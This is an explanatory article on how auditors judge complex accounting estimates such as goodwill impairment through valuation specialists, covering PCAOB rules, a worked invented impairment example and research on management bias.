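# How Financial Auditors Judge Complex Estimates Through Valuation Specialists

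## Accounting estimates, auditors and specialists

A public company issues accounts every year, and its auditor, an outside accounting firm, examines them and gives an opinion on them. Many of the figures are a matter of record, such as the cash in a bank account or the price the company paid for a factory. Others are estimates of things nobody can look up, such as what a patent would sell for, how much of a bank's lending will not be repaid, or what a pension plan will have to pay out over the next fifty years. Some of these estimates are among the largest figures in the accounts. The auditor's opinion covers them too, but few auditors could do the calculations themselves, so audit firms turn to specialists such as appraisers, actuaries and engineers.

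### What an auditor claims

Management prepares the accounts and is responsible for them, while the auditor is responsible for the opinion. In the United States, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) sets the rules for audits of listed companies. Its *AS 1000* (2024), which sets out the auditor's general duties, requires the auditor to obtain "reasonable assurance" that the accounts, taken as a whole, contain no material misstatement, whether from error or from fraud. With that assurance, the auditor can issue an unqualified opinion, a statement that the accounts present the company's position fairly "in all material respects". An auditor who cannot get enough evidence must decline to give an opinion or withdraw from the audit.

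The PCAOB describes reasonable assurance as a high but not absolute level of assurance, and puts no percentage on it. It ties reasonable assurance to audit risk, the risk that the auditor gives an inappropriate opinion on accounts that contain a material misstatement. The auditor has to reduce this risk to "an appropriately low level" by collecting evidence and questioning it, without assuming that management is honest or dishonest. Even a careful audit can therefore miss a misstatement. The auditor also does not vouch for the quality of the company's management, its share price or the exactness of any single figure. An older PCAOB standard, which AS 1000 replaced, stated the limit more bluntly. According to Global Relay's *PCAOB AS 1015*, a summary of that standard, the auditor is "not an insurer" and the report is not a guarantee.

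An audit opinion can be correct even if the accounts contain errors, as long as the errors are not material. The usual American reference on materiality is *Staff Accounting Bulletin No. 99* (1999), written by the staff of the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates US securities markets. The staff considered a company whose errors overstated its net income by 4%. Its management and auditor had accepted the errors because they fell below 5%, a common rule of thumb. The staff allowed 5% as a starting point but said that companies and auditors could not rely on it alone. A misstatement is material if a reasonable person relying on the accounts would very probably have considered it important. A small misstatement can meet that test if it turns a loss into a profit, hides a failure to meet analysts' forecasts or earns an executive a bonus.

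The staff also asked whether an error is in something the company could have measured precisely or in an estimate, and if in an estimate, how imprecise that estimate inherently is. Suppose an insurer earns $100 million a year before tax and reports a $2 billion liability for unpaid claims. By the rule of thumb, a $5 million error in profit starts to look material. That is only 0.25% of the liability, and two competent actuaries working separately would probably differ by more. The range of defensible values for a large estimate can therefore be many times wider than the error that would matter to investors, and the auditor still has to give an opinion.

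### Who inspects the auditors

Congress created the PCAOB in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, after accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom. The PCAOB registers audit firms, sets auditing standards, conducts inspections and disciplines offenders (SEC, 2026). Its inspectors review a selection of finished audits and judge whether the auditor had enough evidence for the opinion. The SEC oversees the PCAOB and approves its budget, which for 2026 is $362.1 million, 9.4% less than the year before. Most of the money comes from a fee on public companies and on securities brokers and dealers (SEC, 2026).

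*PCAOB chair plans to overhaul inspections* (Cohn, 2026) reported in June that the PCAOB's new chairman, Demetrios Logothetis, who spent forty years at the accounting firm EY, wants to build inspections around each firm's system of quality control. This system is the firm's own arrangements for training, assigning and checking its people. Inspectors would still read individual audit files. A statement on the PCAOB's *Supplemental Request for Comment* supports the change by arguing that oversight has been "largely reactive" for too long. The SEC gave final approval in November to the amended version of QC 1000, the standard behind the plan. It takes effect on 15 December 2026, according to *SEC Approval of QC 1000 Amendments a 'Significant Milestone for the PCAOB'* (Bramwell, 2026).

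Outside the United States, one body usually writes the auditing standards and another enforces them. The International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board writes the International Standards on Auditing, which most other countries use in some form. National regulators, such as the Financial Reporting Council in the United Kingdom, inspect auditors. Many national regulators, including the PCAOB, belong to the International Forum of Independent Audit Regulators, which collects their inspection results.

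### Estimates, fair value and the three levels

The PCAOB's *AS 2501*, the standard on auditing estimates, defines an accounting estimate as a measurement in the accounts that "generally involves subjective assumptions and measurement uncertainty". A decision to leave an item out of the accounts can also count. A company's own bookkeepers can make simple estimates from past experience, such as how many years a delivery van will last or what share of customers will never pay. Harder estimates need a model, and the result depends on a few significant assumptions, the ones important enough that the auditor must judge whether each is reasonable. The PCAOB's examples include assumptions where a minor change greatly affects the result, those open to manipulation, and those that depend on what the company intends to do.

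Fair value is a demanding kind of accounting estimate. The international standard, IFRS 13, shares its definition of fair value with American accounting rules. *IFRS 13 Fair Value Measurement*, a guide by the Institute of Chartered Accountants in England and Wales (ICAEW), gives it as the price for selling an asset, or for handing over a liability, in "an orderly transaction between market participants" on the reporting date. "Orderly" rules out the price in a fire sale. The price is what the holder would get on selling, not what the holder once paid. The assumptions must be those that buyers and sellers in the market would make, which may differ from the company's own plans for the asset. For land and other non-financial assets, the standard looks to the "highest and best use", so a firm that means to leave a city-centre site as a car park cannot value it as one if other buyers would pay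 more to build on it.

IFRS 13 then sorts the inputs to a fair value into three levels, which CPDbox's *IFRS 13 Fair Value Measurement*, an explainer for accountants, sets out along these lines:

- **Level 1:** quoted prices for the identical item in an active market. A company that owns a thousand shares in a large listed bank looks up the closing price and multiplies.
- **Level 2:** other inputs that somebody can observe, directly or indirectly. A company holds a bond that rarely changes hands, and works out a price from what similar bonds sold for that week.
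- **Level 3:** inputs that nobody can observe. A company owns a tenth of a private software start-up. The shares have no market, so the company forecasts the start-up's earnings and decides what return a buyer would demand for the risk.

IAS Plus' *IFRS 13*, a summary by the accounting firm Deloitte, explains that a company may use its own data at Level 3 only where observable inputs are lacking, and must take into account whatever it can reasonably find out about the assumptions other buyers would make. The resulting value is the company's estimate of what those buyers would assume in a hypothetical sale. A well-made Level 3 value may be a better guide to an asset's worth than the price the company paid ten years ago, but the auditor has no market price to check it against. The PCAOB notes in AS 2501 that fair values based on trades of identical instruments in an active market generally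 carry a lower risk of misstatement than those based on similar instruments or unobservable inputs.

The levels apply only to fair values. Several of the most difficult estimates, including pension obligations and loan losses, have their own measurement rules, but they too rest on assumptions about future events.

### Which estimates call for specialists

The PCAOB staff's *Considerations for Audit Firms Using the Work of Specialists* (2025) lists work that often involves specialists. The table gives the main estimates from that list and adds loan losses, which the staff used as a worked example.

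| Estimate | What nobody knows for certain | Typical specialist |
|---|---|---|
| Goodwill impairment | Whether a business that the company bought is still worth the amount in the accounts | Business valuer |
| Assets bought in a merger | What the target's brands, patents and customer relationships are worth one by one | Valuer of intangible assets |
| Untraded securities | The price of an instrument that has no market | Valuer of financial instruments |
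| Loan losses | How much borrowers will fail to repay, and what their collateral would fetch | Property appraiser |
| Pensions | How long members will live, and what the promised payments are worth today | Actuary |
| Insurance reserves | The final cost of claims, including some that nobody has reported yet | Actuary |
| Oil and gas reserves | How much a company can profitably get out of the ground | Petroleum engineer |

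When one company buys another, it usually pays more than the value of the separate assets minus the debts, and it records the excess in its accounts as goodwill. If the business later disappoints, the buyer has to write the goodwill down, which is called impairment. Oil reserves differ from the other items on the list because the engineer estimates a quantity, not a sum of money. The accounts use that quantity in several places, including the yearly charge for using up the field and the test of whether the field has lost value, so one engineer's judgment can change several figures at once.

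Such estimates have become larger and more common, and the use of specialists has grown too. The SEC's *Notice of Filing of Proposed Rules on Amendments to Auditing Standards* (2019), in which the PCAOB explained its new rules on specialists, attributes this to more complex business transactions and to accounting rules that require more estimates, particularly of fair value. Until the early 2000s, for example, American companies wrote off goodwill in instalments over as long as forty years, which took only arithmetic. Listed companies must now test it for impairment at least once a year, which can take a full valuation. Banks used to record a loan loss once it had probably happened, but current rules require them to estimate future losses. The notice also quotes a 2016 report that Karin Barac and colleagues wrote for the Institute of Chartered Accountants of Scotland and the UK's Financial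 Reporting Council, which found that "audit teams now include many more experts than in the past".

### Whom each specialist works for

The PCAOB defines a specialist as a person or firm with special skill or knowledge in a field other than accounting or auditing. This excludes experts in income tax and information technology, which the PCAOB treats as specialised areas of accounting and auditing. Two specialists with the same training can work on the same audit, one for the company and one for the auditor.

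A company specialist helps management produce an estimate. The specialist may be an employee or an outside firm, and international standards use the term "management's expert". Management's influence over these specialists varies widely. In one of the PCAOB staff's examples, an oil company employs its own reserve engineer, ties much of the engineer's pay to company earnings and has the engineer report to the chief financial officer. In another, a manufacturer hires an experienced actuary from a highly regarded firm that has many other clients and no other dealings with the manufacturer. The auditor may use either specialist's figures as evidence, but has much more reason to examine the engineer's work closely.

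An auditor's specialist ("auditor's expert" in international standards) helps the audit firm obtain and evaluate evidence about the estimate. Large audit firms employ valuation staff, who join the engagement team that audits the company. Like the rest of the team, they must be independent of the company. A firm without the right person on staff can hire an outside specialist, but must then assess that person's skill and objectivity. Different rules apply to employed and outside specialists, and both are now treated differently from a specialist whom the company uses to prepare its accounts. Until PCAOB amendments took effect, for financial years ending on or after 15 December 2020, auditors had the same duties towards the company's specialist as towards an outside specialist they had hired themselves.

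Management and the auditor can both use specialists for the same estimate. When a company buys a competitor, for example, it may pay an appraisal firm to value the acquired brands. Management uses the valuation in the accounts, and the audit firm asks its own valuation staff to review the appraiser's methods and assumptions. The engagement partner, who is in charge of the audit, must then determine that the important judgments behind the opinion are appropriate and that the evidence supports them. The partner is usually an accountant by training. PCAOB staff concede that an auditor typically lacks the specialist's expertise, and that the specialist's work is highly technical and "often is not entirely transparent to the auditor".

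PCAOB staff say that the auditor must decide whether the company specialist's work provides enough evidence for the figure in the accounts, but need not redo the work or check it against every technical rule of the specialist's field. This is still hard, because the partner has to judge the quality of work in a field they have never practised. However much of the testing the audit firm's own valuation staff do, the partner is still responsible for evaluating their work and so faces the same difficulty.

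## How a model-based estimate is built and tested

Suppose a company bought a competitor some years ago and still runs it as a separate business. The business's carrying amount, which is its value in the company's accounts, is $700 million including goodwill. For the yearly impairment test, the company estimates what the business would fetch in a sale. If the estimate is below $700 million, the company writes off the difference, up to the amount of the goodwill, and its profit before tax falls by the same sum. If the estimate is higher, the accounts stay as they are. The figures here are invented and the model is simpler than most companies use, but real impairment tests run into the same difficulties.

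### The parts of an impairment test

The business has no share price, so the company works out a value from the cash it expects the business to produce. The estimate applies a method to data and assumptions. The data include the past sales, costs and investment of the business, along with outside figures such as interest rates and the share prices of similar companies. Management uses them to forecast that the business will produce $50 million of cash next year, after tax and new investment. It also assumes that this cash flow will grow by 3% a year forever, and that a buyer would want a return of 10% a year, called the discount rate, for taking on the risk.

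The discount rate converts future money into today's money. At 10%, $50 million due in a year is worth $45.5 million now, and the $51.5 million due a year later is worth $42.6 million. Each year adds a little less than the one before, and the endless series adds up to a finite sum:

value = next year's cash flow / (discount rate − growth rate)

With these figures, the value is $50 million divided by 7%, or $714 million. That is $14 million more than the carrying amount, so the company records no write-down. Valuers usually forecast the first five or ten years one by one and use the formula only for the years after that. In this example, 52% of the value comes from cash that the business is expected to produce more than ten years from now.

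The next table gives the result when the two rates move by half a percentage point and the $50 million stays the same.

| Discount rate | Growth rate | Value | Write-down |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.5% | 3.5% | $833m | None |
| 9.5% | 3.0% | $769m | None |
| 10.0% | 3.0% | $714m | None |
| 10.5% | 3.0% | $667m | $33m |
| 10.5% | 2.5% | $625m | $75m |

The $14 million margin disappears if the gap between the two rates is 7.14% instead of 7%, or if next year's cash flow is $49 million instead of $50 million. Travis Harms, a valuer at Mercer Capital, explained in the Journal of Accountancy's *How to audit fair value measurements* that a fair value can involve many assumptions, "each with a range of reasonableness". If half a point either way is reasonable for both rates, the business could be worth anything from $625 million to $833 million.

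### Assumptions that do not fit together

The table treats the $50 million as fixed, but that figure hides another assumption. Suppose the business will earn $55.6 million next year in operating profit after tax. The forecast sets aside 10% of this, about $5.6 million, for new investment, and the other $50 million is the cash flow. A business that wants to grow usually has to spend money on equipment, stock or new products. How fast its profit grows depends on how much it spends and how well the spending pays:

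growth rate = share of profit reinvested × return on new investment

If the business reinvests only 10% of its profit and still grows by 3% a year, every new dollar it invests must bring in 30 cents of extra profit a year. That is three times the return a buyer would require. The spreadsheet doesn't show this 30% return, so nobody at the company has had to defend it.

The next table keeps the growth rate at 3% and the discount rate at 10%, and changes only the return on new investment.

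| Return on new investment | Share of profit the business must reinvest | Next year's cash flow | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 10% | $50.0m | $714m |
| 20% | 15% | $47.2m | $675m |
| 15% | 20% | $44.4m | $635m |
| 10% | 30% | $38.9m | $556m |

If new investment earns a 10% return, the company has to write off $144 million, nearly twice the write-down from unfavorable changes in both rates. Growth then adds no value, because the new investment earns exactly what buyers require. The company is worth the same as a business that paid out its whole profit and never grew, which is $55.6 million divided by 10%, or $556 million. The company avoids a write-down only if its new investment earns about 25% or more.

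An auditor who checked the assumptions one at a time could easily miss this. The business may have reinvested about 10% of its profit in each of the past three years, an industry forecast may support 3% growth, and similar companies may have discount rates near 10%. Each assumption would then have evidence behind it, but the business might also have grown very little in the years when it reinvested so little.

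The forecast could still be right despite the 30% return. A business with a famous brand or popular software can earn such returns, at least for a while. Some of the 3% growth may also be inflation, and a company that can raise its prices may increase its profit without buying much new equipment. Management may be able to justify the 30%, but the justification has to cover every future year, since the formula assumes that the high returns never end.

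The PCAOB requires the auditor to evaluate significant assumptions "both individually and in combination". The assumptions should also be consistent with the company's strategy, its past experience and the assumptions in its other estimates. Comparing assumptions across estimates can reveal, for example, that a company forecasts rising sales in its goodwill test but falling sales when it estimates how much of its stock it will never sell. Auditors do not always follow up the doubts that specialists raise about an estimate. Griffith (2014), in *The Role of Valuation Specialists in Auditing Complex Estimates*, found that auditors tended to discount these doubts when they thought the client was credible.

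### Three ways to test the estimate

AS 2501 replaced three older standards (SEC, 2019). It lets the auditor test the company's process, develop an independent expectation, look at events after the reporting date, or combine these approaches. The auditor should choose based on what they have learned about how the company made the estimate.

To test the company's process, the auditor follows the company's own calculation and examines its data, method and significant assumptions. In the example, the auditor would check that last year's sales and costs are accurate and complete, and that any outside data are relevant and reliable. If the company used a different method to value the business last year, the auditor would have to find out why it changed. If the company knew that two methods gave very different answers, the auditor would also have to find out why it chose the one it did.

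The auditor would then ask what supports the 10%, the 3% and the $50 million. If the growth depends on a new factory, the auditor looks at budgets and board minutes, whether the company has carried out such plans before, and whether it has the money and legal permission to build. For critical accounting estimates, which are highly uncertain and can have a material effect on the company's results, the PCAOB also requires the auditor to understand how management analysed the effect of other reasonably likely assumptions. The size of the change management tests can affect the conclusion. Raising the discount rate by a tenth of a point would lower the value to $704 million and still require no write-down, but raising it by half a point would require one.

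This approach can uncover wrong data, a faulty formula, an unsupported discount rate or a plan the company cannot afford. It can also uncover the 30% return if the auditor works out what the assumptions imply together. Its weakness is that the auditor starts from the company's answer. The PCAOB's *Audit Focus* (2025) warns that auditors may "anchor on management's estimates" and give too much weight to evidence that confirms them. An auditor who only recalculates the model will always get $714 million, and PCAOB staff have found auditors of smaller companies who did little more than recalculate and ask questions.

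An independent expectation is the auditor's own estimate, which the auditor compares with the company's. It may be a single figure or a range, but a range may include only reasonable outcomes, and the auditor needs enough evidence for all of it. Suppose the company carries a business at $700 million and has written off nothing, but the auditor's specialist concludes that the business is worth between $600 million and $680 million. The company should then have written off between $20 million and $100 million. Under PCAOB rules, the misstatement is the difference between the company's figure and the nearest reasonable one, so the auditor would record an error of $20 million, even though the middle of the range implies a write-down of $60 million.

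The auditor's independent expectation may not be fully independent. PCAOB staff allow the auditor to use the company's method and substitute only some of the assumptions. The auditor must then test whatever comes from the company, just as when testing the company's process. If the specialist chooses new discount and growth rates but keeps the $50 million, and nobody tests how much investment that figure depends on, the auditor's own estimate will have the same problem with the 30% return.

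A different method is more likely to expose it. The company's $714 million estimate is almost 13 times next year's after-tax operating profit. If similar businesses had recently sold for 10 or 11 times theirs, the specialist would arrive at $556 million to $611 million. The auditor could not tell from this gap which assumption is wrong, and differences between the businesses might explain it, but the gap would be a reason to go back to the forecast.

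Evidence from events after the reporting date is the closest thing to an outside check. If the company sold the business six weeks later for $640 million, the auditor would have strong evidence that the company should have recorded a write-down of about $60 million. But the price is evidence only to the extent that it reflects conditions on the reporting date. If a major customer left during those six weeks, part of the shortfall would belong to the following year. The PCAOB points out that such changes become more likely as time passes.

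Most companies do not sell a business just after testing its goodwill, so the auditor is more likely to have a few weeks of sales figures than a price for the business. Those figures might show that the $50 million forecast for next year was too optimistic, but they provide almost no evidence about growth in the 2040s or the return on future investment.

### Estimation uncertainty and management bias

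Even a careful and honest company could not work out the exact value of this business. Estimation uncertainty is the imprecision that arises when an estimate depends on things nobody can measure on the reporting date. Eilifsen, Hamilton and Messier (2017), in *The Importance of Quantifying Uncertainty*, trace it to unobservable inputs and to inputs that have varied widely in the past. More work can reduce some of it. A better market study might narrow the range for next year's sales, for example, but no study can establish how the business will grow in thirty years.

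For many Level 3 values, no sale ever shows whether the estimate was right. The company in the example bought its competitor in order to keep it. Next year it will make a new forecast, and nobody will go back to check whether this year's 3% was right. Even a sale for $600 million in three years would not show that today's $714 million was wrong, because interest rates, competitors and the business itself would have changed. An older British version of the international auditing standard on estimates, published by the FRC, distinguishes estimates that forecast an outcome, such as the cost of a lawsuit, from many fair values, which estimate the price on a given day. The company eventually learns what the lawsuit cost, but a later outcome is a poor test of a fair value.

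Management bias is a tendency to choose the data, methods or assumptions that give the answer management wants. It can be deliberate or unconscious. In the example, management may prefer to avoid a write-down because it would reduce profit and amount to admitting that the company overpaid. If the evidence supports a discount rate anywhere between 9.5% and 10.5%, picking 10% is not obviously wrong, but picking 9.5% every year, whatever happens to interest rates, probably is. Estimation uncertainty leaves room for bias, and an auditor can rarely tell the two apart from a single estimate.

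Researchers have found signs of bias in practice. *How Does Accountability and Role Drive Valuation Specialists' Determination of Fair Value?* cites research by Choudhary, which found that managers shifted the estimated value of employee stock options by as much as 7%, equivalent to 3.2% of net income. The paper also reports its own interviews with twenty senior valuation specialists at accounting firms, who help some companies prepare estimates and help auditors evaluate those of others. The specialists described using the room for judgment to support the values management preferred. When they worked for auditors, some chose other methods or inputs so that their own value would not differ materially from the client's. Twenty interviews cannot show how common this is, but it would defeat the purpose of an independent expectation, and the audit files might not show it.

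Auditors therefore have to look for bias across the accounts as a whole. The PCAOB requires them to consider estimates individually and together, along with the cumulative effect of changes in estimates. A company might put its goodwill at the top of the reasonable range and its expected warranty costs at the bottom of theirs. Each figure could be acceptable on its own, but both raise profit. *Understanding the Auditing Requirements for Accounting Estimates and the Use of Specialists* (2020), a guide from the Center for Audit Quality, which is close to the American accounting profession, adds that when the audit team plans its work on fraud, it must discuss how management could manipulate the accounts through biased estimates. The guide also lists features that make an estimate riskier, including subjective assumptions and long, uncertain forecasts. A valuation that assumes cash flows will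 grow for ever relies on such a forecast.

Another check is the retrospective review, in which the auditor compares earlier estimates with what happened. If the company forecast $56 million for the business last year and it produced $48 million, the auditor has good reason to doubt this year's forecast of $50 million. An experiment by Bhattacharjee, Moreno and Wright, reported in *The Impact of Prior Estimate Accuracy and Evidence Strength on Auditors' Scrutiny*, suggests that a record of accurate estimates is harder to use.

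In one study, 63 senior auditors, most from the four largest accounting firms, assessed a Level 3 investment. The client justified its discount rate by pointing to a few similar companies, and the one with the rate most favourable to the client was a poor match. Some auditors learned that the client's past estimates for other investments had needed no material correction, and others learned that those estimates had needed material corrections. Auditors who believed the client's past estimates were accurate rated the same comparisons as more reasonable and accepted a discount rate closer to the one the client wanted. They also rated a poor match and a very poor one about the same. A panel of ten audit partners had said that past accuracy on different investments would not change their view of the comparisons.

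The experiment used one invented client, so the size of the effect in real audits is unknown. Still, it suggests that auditors can misuse a company's good record. The record helps an auditor decide how closely to examine this year's assumptions, but it is not evidence that a particular comparison is good.

### When the reasonable range is wider than materiality

As with the insurer's unpaid claims, the reasonable range here is far wider than materiality. If the company as a whole earns $200 million before tax, materiality might be about $10 million, while the write-down in the first table could be anywhere from nothing to $75 million. Christensen, Glover and Wood (2012), in *Extreme Estimation Uncertainty in Fair Value Estimates*, examined companies' published accounts and found estimates with an imprecision "many times greater than materiality", much of which also affected net income. Eilifsen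 and colleagues report that in one case a fairly small change to an input could move the estimate by as much as 50 times materiality. That figure is an extreme, and it describes how far the value could move, not how wrong it was. It also depends on what counts as a small change.

Wide ranges make it hard for an auditor to insist on a correction. If the evidence supports every value from $625 million to $833 million, the company can record no write-down or one of $75 million, and neither is a misstatement. To object, the auditor would have to narrow the range, for example by showing that the forecast reinvests too little to support its growth. *Auditing Challenging Fair Value Measurements* (Cannon and Bedard, 2017) studied actual audits of difficult fair values and found that auditors often raised the possibility of a correction when they identified problems, but companies seldom made one.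 Only stronger evidence and more widespread problems explained the corrections that reduced profit. Some of the uncorrected problems may have been small, but in other cases the auditor may have had doubts and been unable to prove that the figure was outside the range.

Uncertainty does not always make auditors give way, though. In *The Effects of Uncertainty and Disclosure on Auditors’ Fair Value Materiality Decisions*, Griffin (2010) ran an experiment that separated how subjective the inputs were from how imprecise the resulting value was. Auditors were most likely to require a correction when both were high. Requiring a correction in an experiment is easier than getting a real client to agree to one, which may partly explain why the field study found so few.

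Investors usually see only one number, without the range around it. In 2010 the bodies that write American and international accounting rules considered making companies show how far their Level 3 values would move under other assumptions, but settled for a description in words. Eilifsen and colleagues tested how investors use such information. Some participants saw a fair value with an imprecision well below the auditor's materiality, and others saw one with an imprecision several times above it. Participants rated the more precise value as more reliable only if they also knew the materiality figure, and even then they were no more willing to invest in that company. When people could compare the two companies directly, they strongly preferred the one with less uncertainty.

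Christensen and his co-authors accept that audits and fair values are useful, but they are concerned that auditing standards and regulators may now require more assurance about the most uncertain estimates than auditors can provide. *Commentary on auditing high-uncertainty fair value estimates* (2012) proposes that companies disclose how accurate their past estimates have been and how uncertain their current ones are, alongside changes to audits and to what auditors tell investors. These disclosures would help most with estimates that can eventually be compared with actual outcomes, such as loan losses. For the business in the example, the past record would cover a few years of cash flow forecasts, while most of its value depends on cash flows much further in the future.

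## Who judges what between the company's data and the audit opinion

Suppose the company in the impairment example hired an appraisal firm to value its $714 million business. Before the audit firm signs its opinion, the figure passes from the company's staff to the appraiser, and then to the audit firm's valuation staff, the engagement team, the engagement partner and a quality reviewer. Some of the numbers behind it come from another source, such as a firm that sells market data. Each person in this chain examines some parts of the estimate and accepts the rest.

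A referred judgment is one that a person accepts from someone who seems better placed to make it. The partner accepts the valuation staff's view of the discount rate, and the valuation staff accept the engagement team's word that last year's sales figures are right. Nobody could audit a complex estimate without referred judgments. But whoever accepts one needs to know who made it and on what evidence, which gets harder to tell as the estimate moves from the company's data to the audit opinion.

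### What each person sees

The table follows the $714 million through the chain. Much of what each person hands on reappears in the row below.

| Who | What arrives | What they can check | What they mostly accept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company staff | Sales and cost records, managers' plans | Whether past figures match the records | Other managers' expectations |
| Company specialist | Past results, the $50 million forecast | Method, discount rate, whether the forecast looks plausible | The records, and often the forecast |
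| Data supplier or pricing service | Trades and quotes from the market | Whether prices are recent and correctly recorded | That similar items are similar enough |
| Auditor's specialist | The company's model, the appraiser's report | Method, discount rate, comparisons with similar businesses | Company data that the engagement team tests |
| Engagement team | The specialist's findings, records, budgets, board minutes | Data, plans, fit with the rest of the accounts | Technical conclusions |
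| Engagement partner | Summaries and the most important working papers | Whether the evidence fits together and supports the opinion | Technical conclusions and most of the detailed testing |
| Quality reviewer | Papers on the significant judgments, talks with the partner | Whether the reasoning holds up | That the papers describe the work fully |

Company staff know the business best and may have the most reason to want a high value. They can support last year's sales with invoices, but a forecast of $50 million in sales for next year starts as the expectations of a dozen managers, some more optimistic than others. Once the finance department combines these into one figure, nobody who uses it later can tell which parts were well supported and which were guesses.

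The appraiser takes the forecast and adds a method and a discount rate. Appraisal reports commonly state that management supplied the forecast and that the appraiser did not verify it. This division of work is reasonable, but the report carries the appraiser's name and concludes with a value of $714 million, so a hurried reader could take the $50 million forecast for the appraiser's judgment too. The source of the 3% growth rate may be even less clear. If management suggested it and the appraiser saw no reason to object, each can attribute it to the other.

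The audit firm's valuation staff can read the model, so they are well placed to challenge the method and the discount rate. The engagement team knows more about the company, including whether the new factory is behind schedule. Neither group can judge alone the 30% return on new investment that the forecast implies but does not state, because it takes a valuer to notice it and someone who knows the business to say whether it is believable.

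The partner makes the biggest decision but sees less of the detail than the people who did the work. Under the PCAOB's *AS 1201*, the standard on supervising an audit, the partner can ask others to help review the work but keeps primary responsibility for the audit. The partner must personally review some of the documentation, including the papers on significant findings and those that go to the quality reviewer. Every member of the team must also raise disagreements or concerns about significant accounting and auditing issues with the appropriate people. A junior valuer on the audit firm's staff who finds the 30% return implausible must therefore tell someone, but the partner hears of the concern only if it is passed up to them.

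The engagement quality review is the last check before the audit firm issues its report. A reviewer from outside the engagement team evaluates the team's significant judgments, and the PCAOB's *AS 1220* requires this person's approval before the firm can issue the report. The PCAOB's *Inspection Observations Related to Engagement Quality Reviews* (2023) describes a well-performed review as "a meaningful check on the work performed by engagement teams".

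But the reviewer has little time. The PCAOB's *Engagement Quality Review* found that after AS 1220 took effect, reviewers became involved earlier and spent more hours on their reviews, but the increase was very small next to the total hours of an audit. It found some evidence that audits had improved but could not show that the standard was the cause. *PCAOB Report Highlights Rising Audit Deficiencies Related to Engagement Quality Reviews* (O'Bannon, 2023) reported that 42% of the firms inspected in 2022 were criticized for their quality control over these reviews, up from 37% in 2020. That figure counts firms, so it does not show how often a reviewer approved a bad estimate.

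The reviewer also depends on the team to identify the difficult judgments. If nobody on the team noticed that the growth rate is inconsistent with the forecast, the problem will not appear in the papers, and the reviewer would have to find it without their help.

### Prices from outside suppliers

The appraiser may take interest rates and the share prices of similar companies from an outside data supplier, and for a bond portfolio the supplier may provide the values themselves. A pricing service sells prices for large numbers of securities, including many that did not trade that day. It estimates the prices of those securities from trades in similar ones or from a model. In the customer's data file, an estimated price can look the same as one from an actual trade.

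According to the accounting firm PwC, American rules allow a company to use these outside prices in its accounts only if it has determined that the supplier developed them in line with the fair value standard. The company also needs to know enough about each price to assign it to Level 1, 2 or 3.

The auditor has a similar task when a price comes from a pricing service. The valuation firm Kroll sets out the questions that the PCAOB's standard on estimates adds for these services. If the service based the price on trades in similar instruments, the auditor considers how it found those trades and why it treated them as comparable. If there were no recent trades, the auditor considers how the service developed the price and whether its inputs reflect what buyers and sellers would assume. Answering these questions may take as much valuation skill as checking a company's own model, and the service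 may be less willing than the company to explain its methods.

Sometimes the only evidence of an investment's value is a broker's quote. Kroll's *Are Broker Quotes Sufficient in Estimating Fair Value?* lists what matters about a quote, including whether the broker actually trades that type of instrument, whether the quote reflects conditions on the reporting date and whether it binds the broker. A broker who has to trade at the quoted price loses money by getting it wrong, unlike one who gives a client a non-binding quote as a favour. Kroll, which sells valuation services, recommends getting several quotes where possible, without involving the manager who holds the investment.

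If the company and the auditor's specialist get a price from the same pricing service, they have only one source between them. Suppose the company values a bond at 96 based on the service's quote, and the specialist checks the same service and also finds 96. The match shows that the company copied the price correctly, but it provides almost no evidence that anyone would pay 96.

### American rules at each handover

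The PCAOB's rules for specialists depend on who employs or hires them. Appendix A of *AS 1105*, the standard on audit evidence, covers specialists the company employs or hires. Appendix C of AS 1201 covers specialists on the audit firm's staff, and *AS 1210* covers those the audit firm hires from outside.

| | Company specialist | Specialist on the audit firm's staff | Outside specialist hired by the auditor |
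|---|---|---|---|
| Skill | Auditor assesses it | Auditor assesses it | Auditor assesses it and may not use someone without enough |
| Ties to the company | Auditor assesses whether the company can sway the specialist | Specialist must be independent | Auditor assesses objectivity, and does more checks or hires someone else if ties affect it |
| Scope of the work | Company decides | Auditor and specialist agree and document it | Auditor and specialist agree and document it |
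| The result | Auditor evaluates data, significant assumptions, methods, relevance and reliability | Auditor reviews the report against the agreement and the other evidence | Same review, with more work if the specialist is not objective |

The auditor starts by evaluating the company's appraiser. The PCAOB asks for an assessment of the appraiser's qualifications, experience and reputation, and of any ties that would let the company influence the result. An appraisal firm that earns a third of its income from one client has a reason to please that client, even without personal ties to its managers.

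PCAOB staff do not expect the auditor to redo the specialist's valuation, but the auditor must do more than file the report. The auditor must test the company's data and any outside data just as if the company had done the valuation itself, and the method must suit the accounting rules. This includes testing non-financial company data, such as the list of employees and their ages behind a pension estimate or the geological measurements behind a reserve estimate.

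How the auditor evaluates an assumption depends on where it came from. If the appraiser developed the 10% discount rate, the auditor considers whether it is consistent with relevant information, such as market data, common practice among valuers and the company's other estimates. If management supplied the $50 million forecast, the auditor evaluates it under the same rules as if the company had made the estimate without an appraiser. The auditor therefore has to find out which numbers came from management, and may need to ask about some of them, such as the 3% growth rate.

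The rules set no fixed amount of evidence, but the auditor needs more when the specialist's work matters more to the conclusion, the risk of misstatement is higher, the specialist is less skilled, or the company has more influence over the specialist. In an example from PCAOB staff, a bank holds appraisals of the properties that secure its loans. The auditor should pay more attention to the appraisal for a large loan whose value depends mainly on the property than to the appraisal for a small loan with little risk of default. If the auditor has serious enough doubts about a specialist, the auditor may decide not to use the specialist's work.

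When the valuation specialists work for the audit firm, their written agreement with the auditors matters most. It must state who tests the data, who evaluates the significant assumptions and who evaluates the methods. The partner and senior members of the team must also make sure the two groups coordinate. These rules are meant to keep each group from assuming the other has covered something, but they depend on how well the agreement divides the work. If it assigns the discount rate to the specialists and the forecast to the auditors, there may be nobody responsible for checking whether the two make sense together.

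When the valuers report back, the PCAOB requires the reviewers to evaluate whether the report matches the agreement and whether its conclusions fit the valuers' own results, the other evidence and what the auditors know about the company. A partner with no valuation training can do much of this, such as noticing that the valuers' assumptions conflict with the company's other estimates or that the report comes with a disclaimer. The partner will find it much harder to judge whether the valuers used a suitable method, even though an unsuitable method is one of the problems that ordinarily call for more work.

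If the valuers conclude that the business is worth only $650 million, the team must do more work, or ask the valuers to do more, until it has addressed the contradiction. That work may show that the valuers misunderstood the business, or it may support a write-down of $50 million. The partner decides when the matter is settled, and the valuers cannot veto that decision. The rules cannot prevent a team from asking for more analysis until the valuers' doubts fade, although the working papers should record those doubts.

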